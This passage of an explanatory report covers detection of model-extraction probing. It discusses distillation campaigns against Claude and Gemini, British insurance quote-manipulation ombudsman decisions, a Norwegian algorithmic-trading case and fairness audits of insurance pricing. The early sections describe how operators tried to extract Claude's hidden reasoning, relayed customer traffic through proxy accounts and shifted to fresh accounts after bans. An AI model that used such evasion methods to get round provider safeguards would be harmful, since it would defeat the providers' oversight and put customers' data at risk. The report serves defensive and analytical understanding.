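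A shared instruction can also expose a campaign whose questions have little in common. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that covered a wide variety of tasks, apparently to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The attackers told Gemini to reason in the language of the user's question. Google recognised the attack in real time, and the repeated instruction was probably a better clue than the subject matter. When Khilar simulated a campaign of generated prompts on many subjects, the two-scale test caught it in only about 1% of weeks.

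Shared payment methods and similar requests sent at coordinated times exposed DeepSeek's accounts in the February case. This pattern suggested to Anthropic that someone was dividing one workload among them. Payment details were probably less useful for linking accounts in Alibaba's campaign, where accounts used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and home internet connections.

Anthropic traced another campaign to MiniMax through request metadata and technical details of the systems behind the accounts, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it was able to see MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Many accounts switching at once could help a provider link them, but a switch by one account is weak evidence because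 many honest developers also try a new model on its first day.

Some operators left identifying metadata in their requests. Anthropic used it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. A more careful operator would not leave this metadata, so the campaigns that providers have reported may have been run less carefully than the ones they have missed.

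One company tested Claude's defences before it started collecting answers. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic writes that most of the techniques failed, so the test would have produced a long run of failures, much like the declined payments in card testing. A bank could count failed attempts if someone tried thousands of wordings to make its assistant explain a fraud rule.

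### Why a relay is the hard case

Anthropic found that Moonshot, in its ten-day operation, forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Each of the 5,380 accounts sent about 39 requests a week, not far above the roughly 33 at which Khilar's simulated accounts looked like ordinary users. The relayed requests also read naturally, because real people had written them to get real answers.

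The simulated attackers' main obstacle was a shortage of convincing prompts, but a company that relays its customers' requests has a constant supply. If the relayed requests follow the same distribution as honest traffic, Khilar's theorem on lookalike groups implies that a provider may not be able to detect them from the queries alone.

A relay may still look different in practice. Khilar points out that one account might carry several people's conversations, or the operator might forward only the most valuable requests. An account that switched between a German tax question and a Korean programming task every few minutes would be unusual. DeepSeek forwarded only some of the requests that came through certain programming tools, but many of Anthropic's honest customers also use such tools. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so nobody has published a measure of how much these differences help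 detection.

Anthropic detected the Moonshot relay but didn't explain in its report which clue came first. It usually starts with metadata that suggests an account belongs to a proxy network. Moonshot also sent unusual requests to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from the saved exchanges, which may have made the operation easier to notice. A company that only forwarded questions and kept the visible answers would not need such requests.

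### Countermeasures

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise suspicious requests, and behavioural fingerprints, which describe patterns in how accounts use the service. It also has tools that look for coordination across many accounts. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts.

After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of proxy accounts before it acts, so that it can ban them together. This approach gives the accounts' operator less warning, but presumably more time to collect answers.

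Account verification makes replacement accounts harder to get. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. By September it could also require users to prove their identity if it saw signs that they were reselling access or were in a country it doesn't serve. This is less of a burden than verifying everyone, because most honest users never see the check.

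Providers also try to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can make a copied model perform worse. Strong safeguards can lead an operator to target other models instead. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

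That is one reason for companies to share what they find. Anthropic passes technical details to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. Sharing can also reveal several campaigns at once. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the three companies used the same proxy services. The joint advisory calls for wider sharing between the US government, private companies and allied countries, according to CyberScoop.

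The advisory's most contentious recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that an honest customer flagged by mistake could get worse answers without knowing it, the same risk described earlier for noisy scores.

Neither Anthropic's two reports nor Google's gives a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often that would happen. Providers may have an easier task than the insurer in the earlier example, where probers held one account in 10,000. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000, or one in 400, belong to a campaign, and its detector flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 22,500 campaign accounts, so about 69% of its flags would be right, but it would also flag 9,975 accounts that belong to honest customers.

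### A bank as customer and target

None of these disclosures describes anyone copying a model owned by a bank, insurer or payment company. But the providers' defences could affect a bank that builds an assistant on Claude or Gemini, and someone could also use that assistant to extract information.

The bank's own traffic may look much like a campaign to the provider. The bank's software puts the same instructions before every customer's question and sends thousands of requests a day. Several departments may pay with the same card and all move to a new model the day the bank approves it. The bank may also switch automatically to another provider during an outage. The advisory describes automatic switching between routes as a tactic of distillers, although distillers switch when a provider blocks them.

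If a provider blocked the bank by mistake, the bank would notice at once and could complain. Altered answers would be much harder to notice, and the bank would pass them on to its customers. The bank could check for them by sending the same test questions every day and comparing the answers, but this is a form of benchmarking, which Khilar's detectors often mistook for distillation. It would be safer for the bank to tell the provider in advance which accounts it uses and what tests it runs, and to agree whom to contact if something goes wrong. If providers share their suspicions, a mistake by one of them could also affect the bank's backup provider.

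Criminals can also run a campaign through an honest company's account. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a model. If someone stole a bank's key, their requests would arrive under the bank's name, and the bank could be billed for them and banned from using the model. In a separate hacking case in the same report, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. An alert for unusual daily spending could reveal such a theft much sooner.

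Buying model access through an intermediary can expose customers' data. The conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed into Claude included names, email addresses and company data, and many came through routing services that pass requests to different models. A bank that used such a service might not know which company had read its customers' messages, or which model had answered them.

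The bank's assistant is also a relay, though a legitimate one, because it forwards customers' questions to the provider. Someone could extract answers from the provider's model by posing as a bank customer. The provider would see those questions under the bank's account, mixed in with other customers' questions, and may not know who asked what. The bank knows who its customers are, but it sees only the traffic on its own service, not the many other services the provider sees. The bank could help by attaching a scrambled customer number to each request, so that the provider could report a suspicious customer without learning their name.

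A competitor might also want to copy what makes the bank's assistant different, such as its answers about products or how it handles complaints. That would probably take far fewer queries than copying a general model. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A bank that watched only for millions of queries could miss a copying effort that needed a few thousand.

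Requiring customers to log in gives the bank a strong defence, because every extra account needs a verified name. An assistant on the bank's public website lacks this protection, so the bank could limit it to general questions, cap messages from each device, and keep anything based on the bank's own rules or models behind the login.

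## Disputed cases in insurance pricing and trading

British car insurers already refuse to quote for people who change their answers in suspicious ways. Some of those people complain, and if they are unhappy with the insurer's reply, they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public body that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Its published decisions contain some of the few public details about how the insurers' rules work and what evidence an insurer had when challenged.

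Insurers look for what they call quote manipulation, which means changing the facts in a quote request to lower the price. Customers also change their answers to correct mistakes or compare real options, so the insurer has to guess why an answer changed.

### Limits on quotes and changes

According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5544859* (2025), the insurer LV limits how many quotes a person can get in a set period, much like a velocity check on card payments. LV also has "alteration rules" that compare a request with earlier ones and react to certain changes. LV's examples were one person's details appearing on different cars, and several drivers at the same address or on the same car. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4920870* (2024), another insurer, First Central, declines customers who change certain answers on a comparison site within a set period.

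An alteration rule can catch someone who sends very few queries, which a limit on the number of quotes can't. But many ordinary households also match it. Suppose a couple is choosing between two cars and wants to know which partner would be cheaper to insure as the main driver. They need four quotes, which put each person on two cars, two drivers on each car and two drivers at one address, and so match every pattern LV listed.

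Neither insurer had to publish its limits, because the ombudsmen treat underwriting criteria (the rules for which risks an insurer accepts) as commercially sensitive. Secrecy makes it harder for people to stay just under a limit, but it also prevents honest shoppers from knowing how many quotes they can safely request.

### Three rejected complaints

Mr S found a quote from First Central on a comparison site, but the insurer declined to cover him without telling him why. First Central told the Financial Ombudsman Service that he had obtained more than 40 quotes and triggered its rule on changed answers. An investigator, who makes the service's first informal recommendation, at one point suggested that First Central refund the difference between its quote and what Mr S eventually paid, plus £150. The investigator later dropped the refund but still recommended the £150, because First Central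 had not produced its underwriting criteria. The ombudsman, who had seen the criteria, rejected the whole complaint.

The evidence that Mr S had altered his answers to get a lower price was weak. He had mentioned around 30 quotes and said that a driver with his age, experience and clean licence should pay about half as much. The ombudsman inferred from this that he could have changed or left out information to see if the price fell, but did not identify any false answer. One search on a comparison site can return prices from dozens of insurers, and many drivers who have never altered an answer think their insurance costs too much. Mr S didn't reply to the provisional decision, so nobody raised these objections.

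LV's customer, Mr A, was about to buy a car. On 3 July 2024 he got several online quotes for cover starting the next day. Early on 4 July he went back and changed the start date, lowered his estimated mileage and used a different job title. He also corrected the spelling of his surname and the details of a previous claim. LV gave him at least two more quotes, then told him it couldn't insure him and blocked further quotes.

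Mr A phoned to ask why LV wouldn't quote. He said one adviser blamed the number of quotes, another blamed the changes, and LV also blamed the car. He didn't believe the car was the reason, because he had tried a different car and a different address and LV still wouldn't quote. Those attempts may have made matters worse, since LV's rules are triggered when one person's details appear on different cars. In a recorded call, an adviser suspected a problem with the dates. LV eventually said the changes and the type of car had together triggered the block, but it could no longer access the data that would have shown exactly what happened.

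The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted this explanation and rejected the complaint. It relied on LV's general account of its rules and had no record of which rule Mr A had triggered. In the Service's *DRN-4933619*, by contrast, another insurer, Advantage, had raised a price after a customer filled in missing details. Advantage produced a spreadsheet of his earlier quotes, so the ombudsman could check what had changed.

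Mr A needed insurance and had no other offer, so he activated his first quote, although the cover started slightly sooner than he needed and cost more than some later quotes. If that first quote still contained the misspelt surname and the wrong claim details, the block left him with a less accurate policy than the one he had been trying to buy, which the ombudsman did not discuss.

Tesco Underwriting had much better evidence against its customer, Mr B. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5742209* (2025) recounts that Mr B or someone acting for him had requested quotes both with and without the penalty points on his driving licence. The application to buy the policy left out the points, which lowered the price. Tesco gave him seven days' notice of cancellation on the day the policy was due to start. It then let him cancel it himself, but recorded quote manipulation as the reason on a database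 that other insurers use.

Mr B said he had only wanted to see the difference in price, and his girlfriend had submitted the application with the wrong information. The ombudsman held that Tesco had treated him fairly. Tesco could identify a specific answer that was false when he bought the policy, whoever had filled in the form.

### Comparing quotes and buying on false facts

The ombudsman in the Tesco case wrote that there "isn't anything inherently wrong" with getting quotes using different information. The ombudsman considers it quote manipulation only if the customer then buys a policy using incorrect information that lowers the price. Insurers use the term more broadly, to cover the quotes even without a purchase.

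In *DRN-3820511*, the Financial Ombudsman Service ruled against Advantage because the insurer could not show that Mr M had given a false answer when he bought his policy. He had made more than 50 searches before buying it in July 2022, entering a wide range of jobs, mileages and uses of the car. A few days later, Advantage decided to cancel the policy because of his "on-line activity". Mr M explained that he was applying for jobs and wanted to know how a new one might affect his premium. He said he then saw the full list of occupations and became curious about what a chicken sexer, a comedian or a water diviner would pay.

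The ombudsman considered two explanations. Mr M might have been looking for whatever answers gave the lowest price, true or not, or he might have been curious. The ombudsman thought it unlikely that anyone would seriously plan to buy car insurance as a water diviner. There were also sensible reasons to vary the other answers, such as working out whether driving to work would cost less than public transport.

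The ombudsman decided the case under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, the law on what customers must tell insurers. As the ombudsman applied it, Advantage could cancel only if Mr M had given inaccurate information when he bought the policy, even though the insurer's own terms allowed it to cancel on suspicion. The service asked Advantage which of his answers was wrong, but Advantage never said. It had to reinstate the policy or pay any extra cost of a replacement, delete its records of the cancellation and pay him £100.

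Mr M won his complaint and Mr S lost, although Mr M had made more searches and entered some obviously untrue details. The main reason was that Advantage had already sold Mr M a policy. The ombudsmen treat a refusal to sell a policy as a commercial decision, so an insurer can turn a customer away over a pattern of quotes that would not justify cancelling an existing policy.

Blocking someone before purchase therefore fits poorly with the ombudsman's distinction. When LV blocked Mr A, he had not bought a policy using false details, and some of his changes had made his details more accurate. If there is nothing wrong with comparing quotes, LV penalised him for acceptable behaviour. Researchers who audit insurance prices by changing one detail at a time could trigger the same rules.

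Insurers have two reasons to act before the sale. Stopping a false application can spare the customer from finding out after an accident that the policy is void. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Quote manipulation is an indicator of higher claims risk* also argues that people who change their answers cost more to insure. If that is true, an insurer could have a commercial reason to refuse them even when their final answers are correct. LexisNexis sells software that detects changed quotes, so it has an interest in insurers believing this.

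An insurer could instead ask for proof of the changed answer, such as a licence record, before selling the policy. This would test whether the final answer is true, which is what the ombudsman cares about. It works less well for facts that nobody can check yet, such as next year's mileage. The customer also needs a working way to respond. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5535052* (2025), Aviva noticed a possible problem with Mr R's data and asked him to phone. He waited about 80 minutes, gave up and kept applying online, where Aviva's systems declined him. The original problem seems to have been fraud at his former address, and the data suggested that he may have been the victim.

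An unanswered check can therefore lead to the repeated requests that insurers find suspicious, much as failed payments lead honest merchants to retry. The ombudsman thought Aviva's £60 offer for the inconvenience was fair, and otherwise rejected Mr R's complaint.

### Cancellations and fraud records

A declined quote does limited harm if the insurer keeps it to itself and the customer can buy elsewhere. LV and Aviva said that they had not passed the refusals on and that customers need not declare them. But customers may not know this. Mr R told insurers that he had been declined, and his quotes became much more expensive. He understandably thought he had to tell them, because insurers' forms include questions such as whether any insurer has ever declined a policy.

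A cancelled policy is more serious, since the customer usually has to declare it for years. In *Hastings Direct Insurance Cancelled*, a thread on a consumer forum, Dosty describes a new driver whose quotes rose 78%, from £1,783 to £3,168, after a cancellation. Dosty had varied the mileage between 3,000 and 5,000, tried 10,000 once out of curiosity, and added the father's speeding conviction after learning of it. Nobody has verified this account. If it is accurate, the driver made a correction that would normally raise the price, and a rule that reacts only to changes that lower the price would have ignored it.

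Records can also cause a second dispute. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5742182* (2025), the insurer Alwyn cancelled Mr B's policy because he had said that no insurer had ever cancelled one. An earlier insurer had begun to cancel his policy for quote manipulation, then let him cancel it himself. The facts match the Tesco case, although the decision does not name the earlier insurer. The ombudsman upheld this complaint because the earlier insurer had told Mr B in writing that the cancellation was at his request, so he had answered honestly. Alwyn had to correct its records and pay him £200.

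A firm needs still more evidence to record someone on a fraud database. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5182076* (2025) explains that the firm must investigate thoroughly and typically has to show dishonesty. The customer had failed to mention a conviction and two earlier claims, but he corrected his answers by phone as soon as the broker, Adrian Flux, asked him to validate them. The broker could refuse to continue his policy, but it had to remove his details from the fraud database.

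A customer may suffer for quotes that someone else requested. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3674085* (2022), Markerstudy found that someone had requested several quotes for Mr N's car using false details. The requests came from a "ghost broker", a fraudster who arranges cover with false information. Mr N said he stopped using the broker once he saw the wrong details on a certificate. The ombudsman ordered Markerstudy to remove a fraud-database entry and pay Mr N £200, because the insurer had no suspicions about the details he had given for his own policy.

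The same ombudsman nevertheless accepted the cancellation, because Markerstudy's terms allowed it to cancel with seven days' notice and the false quotes were a good enough reason. This is hard to reconcile with the Advantage decision, which required a false answer from the customer. Ombudsmen decide what is fair in each case, so an insurer can't treat either decision as a firm rule.

Shared devices and logins cause similar confusion. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4574183*, the insurer UKI said that Miss A, or a relative using her account, had given conflicting information in different quotes. An investigator accepted that UKI could bar her from its brands, but found too little evidence of fraud to justify cancelling her policy.

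At least one insurer has acted on a false report about a customer's quotes. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5796608*, Sabre had a report that Miss K had looked for quotes with a different postcode. Sabre learned that the report was wrong only after she had taken her complaint to the service. It apologised and offered her £275. It also said it could have continued the policy if she had supplied the information it asked for.

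These decisions can't show how often the rules are wrong, because they leave out customers who accept a refusal or never learn why a price rose, as well as people who successfully manipulated a quote.

### How many people change their answers

In Insurance Post's *Millions are multiple manipulators when seeking car insurance*, the data company Percayso Inform reported that only 28.7% of people gave fully consistent information across their quotes over a year, and more than a third changed five or more items. Percayso also examined 360 million quotes from 2022 and 2023 and found that manipulation had risen by at least 20%, according to Insurance Post's *Scale of motor insurance quote manipulation laid bare*.

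Percayso sells software to detect quote manipulation. *Quote intelligence partnership with Percayso* (2022), Percayso Inform's announcement of a contract with the insurer Ageas, defines quote manipulation as deliberately changing details to get a cheaper quote that doesn't reflect the real risk. The 28.7% figure doesn't measure this, because a change between two quotes doesn't show why the customer made it or which answer is true. Mr A's corrected surname and Mr B's missing penalty points could therefore both count as inconsistencies.

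The figure is more useful as a warning about false alarms. If seven in ten people change something, a rule that flags any change would flag most of the market. A stricter rule might flag only the third of British shoppers who changed five or more answers. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Auto Insurance Quote Manipulation White Paper* suggests that up to 8% of new shopping events (customers' searches for a policy) in the United States could involve manipulation. If the same were true of British shoppers, the stricter rule would be right at most 24% of the time, even if it caught every manipulator. This is only an illustration, because the two companies count different things in different countries.

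LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Insurance Quote Manipulation Flagged* (2022) compares the attitudes of about 1,500 British motor insurance buyers surveyed in each of two years.

| View of changing or omitting information to cut the premium | January 2018 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change is acceptable | 12% | 21% |
| Some changes are acceptable | 31% | 27% |
| Unacceptable | 57% | 52% |

The share who found any change acceptable nearly doubled, but the share who accepted at least some changes rose only from 43% to 48%. The wording may have raised both figures, because people who chose the first option also had to agree that insurers and brokers "charge too much as it is". Some may have been expressing annoyance about prices. The survey didn't ask whether they had ever given false information. LexisNexis published the survey to launch a product that detects changes between quotes.

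Survey results also vary widely. In Actuarial Post's *70 percent think its ok to manipulate motor insurance quotes*, LexisNexis reported that half of respondents found manipulation "completely acceptable" and only 10% found it unacceptable. These results differ so much from the company's other survey that neither is a sound basis for estimating how many customers cheat.

Some people give false details for reasons other than price. Actuarial Post's *Costs soar for 32 percent of drivers giving false details* reports that 32% of drivers admitted entering false information on comparison sites, and that many, but not all, were trying to lower the quote. Some invented a name and address. The research firm Consumer Intelligence found that shoppers who gave real details received a fifth more quotes, because some insurers declined people whose identity they couldn't confirm.

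The LexisNexis product compares quotes from across the motor insurance market, and insurers can use the result when setting prices. The comparison could reveal someone who spreads requests over many insurers. It also gives shoppers less assurance that a declined quote will stay private. LV didn't tell other insurers that it had blocked Mr A, but an insurer with access to a shared quote history could see the same changes and reach the same conclusion. A shopper might then pay more without being refused a quote, and would have little reason to suspect that earlier quotes had affected the price.

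### Two day traders and a trading program

An insurance quote doesn't commit either party to a sale, so an insurer can separate a customer's tests from the eventual purchase. On a stock exchange, someone who wants to see how a trading program reacts often has to trade with it. Two Norwegian day traders did this between November 2007 and March 2008, and the authorities prosecuted them for market manipulation.

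The program belonged to Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. Timber Hill was a market maker, which means it offered to buy and sell the same shares throughout the day and earned the difference between its two prices. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the traders independently noticed a weakness in the program, which moved both its prices after every trade in some rarely traded shares, however few shares changed hands. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," one of them told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reported.

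The traders first bought a fairly large number of shares at the program's normal price. They then made a series of small purchases, each of which made the program raise its price, and sold everything back to it at the higher price. They also did the reverse, selling first and then using small sales to push the price down.

Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and it raises both prices by 1 krone each time a trader buys and lowers them by 1 krone each time a trader sells. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then ten each at 102, 103, 104 and 105, for a total of 105,140 kroner. The program now buys at 104. The trader sells it 520 shares at that price and the other 520 at 103, receiving 107,640 kroner and making 2,500 before fees. The program loses money because it counts a purchase of ten shares as the same evidence of demand as a purchase of 1,000.

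The traders had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else's orders disturbed the pattern, and they sometimes lost money. The charges covered 42 occasions for one trader, with a gross profit of 243,000 kroner, and 30 for the other, with a gross profit of 156,442 kroner, an average of about 5,500 kroner per occasion.

The Oslo stock exchange's monitoring system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. *Robotsaken*, a presentation on the investigation (Kjøde, 2010), lists the signs as sharp price swings within the day and the involvement of the same three exchange members in every case, usually with 80% to 90% of the volume. An exchange can compare members this way because it sees all their trades. But the alarms depended on the effect on prices, so they would probably have missed a trader who made a few small trades to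 learn how the program behaved and then stopped.

### Conviction and acquittal

Oslo District Court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to give up 270,000 kroner between them. The court held that the only purpose of the small trades was to make the program react. It also stressed that the men were charged with misleading the market as a whole, not Timber Hill.

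The court of appeal acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the law. The small purchases could suggest demand for the shares that did not exist, and the resulting prices were artificial. Those prices lasted only minutes, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that even one second could be enough. In that case, a trader bought 4,350 shares at 73 euros during that second, before the price settled at 80.15 euros.

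The judges disagreed about an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that a statute's wording covers but its makers did not mean to punish. For the majority, the main considerations were how the market viewed the conduct and whether it had harmed the market or could have done so. They acknowledged that the traders had clearly meant to move the price and had no respectable purpose for doing so. But they gave several reasons for acquitting them:

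- Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded the trading as generally accepted.
- The traders acted openly and gave no false information. The price moved because of how Timber Hill had programmed its system.
- They traded on a small scale and usually took only part of the shares on offer, so other investors had little reason to think that the price should change.
- Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices so irrationally, which removed an inefficiency from the market.

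The majority also considered how a conviction would affect automated trading in general. A firm may reasonably choose a simple program and accept that others will sometimes profit from its predictable behaviour, because a better program could cost more than it saves. The majority was uneasy about using criminal law to limit how other investors adapt to such a program. Even so, the judge who wrote the leading opinion had doubts about her conclusion.

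The two dissenting judges saw a difference between discovering the weakness and exploiting it for months. They argued that traders who found such a flaw should have told the financial regulator and asked whether they could continue to use it. They also rejected the idea that the program was just another poor trader, because a person would soon have noticed the losses and changed tactics, whereas the program repeated its mistake until someone reprogrammed it. They doubted that the harm was limited to Timber Hill, because price swings in one of the shares had affected the derivatives of the bank DnB, whose head of derivatives contacted the exchange several times.

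Neither side treated learning how the program behaved as an offence in itself. They disagreed about trades that moved a public price, which a car insurance quote doesn't do. The majority's tolerance is also hard to apply to insurance because the traders told Timber Hill nothing false and took a real risk on every trade, while a driver who hides penalty points gives the insurer false information and pays less for the risk.

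The judgment gave no general permission to manipulate prices when the other party is a machine. A month later, the prosecutor pointed out in a presentation, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), that all five judges had found a breach of the law's wording and that new EU rules were on the way. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, has since applied those rules. Its *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision to impose a fine, quotes a provision that expressly covers algorithmic trading and includes orders that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. A court judging the same trades today would have to start from that provision.

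## Honest heavy users and the rules that make room for them

The Norwegian traders learned how a program behaved so they could profit from it. Researchers who audit prices study models in much the same way to check whether the models treat people fairly, so a firm that blocks probers may also block auditors.

### An audit of Italian car insurance

In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) tested whether a driver's gender or birthplace changed the price of compulsory motor insurance. EU law bans insurers from using gender to set premiums, and Italy's insurance regulator has asked them not to use country of birth. The researchers couldn't inspect the insurers' models, so they invented drivers and requested quotes for them on a popular comparison website.

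The researchers combined two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two yearly mileages and six levels of claims history. After removing 18-year-olds with a car too powerful for them to drive legally, they had 2,160 driver profiles. They sorted these into 180 blocks of 12 that differed only in gender and birthplace, and sent the queries in each block one after another in random order. They ended each of the last 71 blocks by repeating its first query exactly. Any difference between those two quotes had to come from something other than the driver's details, such as a price update.

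To avoid disrupting the website, the researchers sent fewer than 200 queries a day over 17 days in July 2020. They collected 19,608 prices from nine companies. The table compares pairs of drivers who differed in one detail, using the average of the five lowest prices each driver received.

| Comparison | Median extra price | Pairs within €5 of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €84 | 5% |
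| Born in Laos, not Milan | €78 | 6% |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €39 | 9% |
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €7 | 5% |
| Woman, not man | €0 | 39% |
| Identical queries | €0 | 89% |

Birthplace clearly affected the price, and in extreme cases a driver born in Laos paid €1,000 more than one born in Milan. Neither gender got lower prices overall, but switching the gender changed the price by more than €5 in 61% of pairs, compared with 11% for identical queries. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use birthplace or gender, which suggests that insurers can manage without them.

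Riskier drivers also saw fewer offers. The 18-year-olds received 7.1 prices on average and the 32-year-olds 9.8. In 26% of otherwise identical pairs, the company that was cheapest for the 32-year-old made no offer to the 18-year-old.

Individual drivers would struggle to discover how birthplace affects their premiums. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, a customer explains that insurers' systems already hold personal details linked to the Italian tax code, so customers can't see what they would pay with a different birthplace. These identity checks make probing harder, but they also stop people from testing how an insurer treats them.

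### Why an audit looks like probing

A similarity detector would probably flag each block of 12 nearly identical queries. A cap of ten queries a day would have lengthened the audit from 17 days to more than seven months.

The audit also collected enough information to copy a simple price formula. If an insurer multiplies a base price by one factor for each of the seven details, the formula has 18 unknown numbers. The one company that quoted for every driver supplied 2,160 prices for working them out.

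The auditors chose all their queries in advance, whereas someone searching for a threshold chooses each query in response to the last answer. Lee and colleagues' timing detector looks for queries that depend on earlier answers, so it might let an audit through. It might also miss a prober who planned every query beforehand, as the one Aïvodji and colleagues simulated could.

Blocking can make an audit less complete. In *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the Italian study with 7,680 queries in January 2024. They sent about 700 a day through proxies that changed their internet address, much as a card tester might. The website still blocked their automatic collection, so they entered some queries by hand and left out the values they thought least relevant, including age 18. As a result, they couldn't check whether the youngest drivers still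 saw fewer offers.

The price gaps by birthplace persisted. For the average of the five cheapest prices, the median surcharge compared with a driver born in Milan was €252 for a driver born in Morocco, €128 for one born in China and €113 for one born in Naples. The website's defences slowed the researchers but didn't stop them, and a prober willing to type in queries by hand could also have got past those defences. Rondina and colleagues also published their data, so others can now study it without sending any queries.

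Some audits need no queries. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) used publicly available premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas with large minority populations than in white areas with comparable risk. The data covered postal areas rather than individual drivers, so the paper presents this as an illustration of its method and not as a definitive audit. Publishing prices lets auditors work without triggering a detector, but it also gives competitors the same information.

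### An audit that sees only comparisons

Another option is to tell the auditor less in each answer. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the auditor can't ask for the decision on a single applicant. Each query contains one applicant from each group, such as a man and a woman, and the answer is the difference between the two decisions:

*f*(man, woman) = *h*(man) − *h*(woman).

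Here *h* is the lender's model, which gives 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so the answer is +1, 0 or −1.

Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and the auditor compares random pairs of one man and one woman. The answer is +1 in the 30% of pairs where the bank approves only the man, −1 in the 20% where it approves only the woman, and 0 in the rest. The average answer is 0.1, which equals the ten-percentage-point gap between the approval rates. The paper proves that the average equals the gap however the auditor pairs the applicants, as long as each group keeps its usual mix of people. The auditor can also average the answers for pairs with particular incomes to find where the gap is largest.

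The paper tested the method on three public data sets, including German Credit. After 1,000 queries, the method's estimates of the gap were generally more accurate than those of an auditor who sampled individual decisions or one who first tried to copy the model. But copying could produce almost no error when the auditor identified the exact model from a list of candidates.

The comparisons still reveal some of the bank's individual decisions. An answer of 0 doesn't show whether the bank approved both applicants or refused both. But +1 means it approved the man and refused the woman, and −1 means the reverse. In the example, half of the answers are +1 or −1, and each of these reveals both decisions.

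An auditor who could choose the pairs freely would learn even more. An answer of +1 means that the bank approves the man and refuses the woman. Comparing any other man with that woman then gives *h*(man) − 0, which is the bank's decision on him. Comparing other women with the approved man reveals the decisions on them in the same way. After the first +1, every query reveals at least one decision, as ordinary access would.

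The paper's protocol prevents this by setting the rule for drawing pairs before the audit begins. The auditor can choose which of the drawn pairs to send but can't make up new ones. An appendix shows that, for a simple kind of linear model, an auditor who could choose pairs freely could reconstruct the model exactly from the answers. A bank that offered such an interface would therefore have to control the pairing.

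### What the hardness theorem guarantees

The paper's hardness theorem concerns a prober with a list of candidate models and a list of allowed comparisons. The prober wants to know whether some set of at most *B* comparisons would distinguish every candidate from every other. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete by relating it to the minimum test cover problem.

The proof starts with a doctor who has a list of diseases and a list of tests, and wants the smallest set of tests that can tell every disease apart. It turns each disease into a model and each test into a pair of loan applicants. Every model approves the first applicant and refuses the second only if its disease would give a positive result, so the comparison is 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. A fast method for choosing the comparisons would also choose the doctor's tests, and nobody knows a fast method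 that works for all such lists.

Finding a small enough set of comparisons is hard, but copying the model may not be, because a prober who can send every allowed comparison doesn't need a small set. The theorem is also about identifying a model exactly, and a prober may be content with a copy that agrees with the original 98% of the time.

In the proof, every model approves the first applicant in each pair, so asking only for the decision on the second would reveal just as much. Choosing the smallest set of ordinary queries is therefore as hard in the worst case as choosing the smallest set of comparisons, yet researchers have copied many models with ordinary queries.

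The better evidence for the interface comes from the paper's experiments, where it revealed substantially less about which model the bank was using than an audit that reconstructed the model. However, one chart measures this by the number of individual decisions the auditor sees. If the chart counts a +1 as revealing no decisions, it understates the leak.

A bank that can recognise an auditor's queries could also answer them more fairly than it treats its customers. To guard against this, the paper has a version of the method that replaces each query with a series of similar ones and uses the most common answer. The number of repeats for each query is

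2 ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (1 − 2*β*)²,

where *N* is the number of queries the audit would need with an honest bank, *δ* is the accepted risk of failure and *β* is the chance that an answer is misleading. If *N* is 100, *δ* is 5% and *β* is 40%, the auditor sends each query 415 times, or 41,500 queries in all. An auditor who doesn't trust the bank may therefore have to send far more repetitive traffic than one who does, which makes the audit even easier to mistake for an attack.

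### Counting a search for a loan as one enquiry

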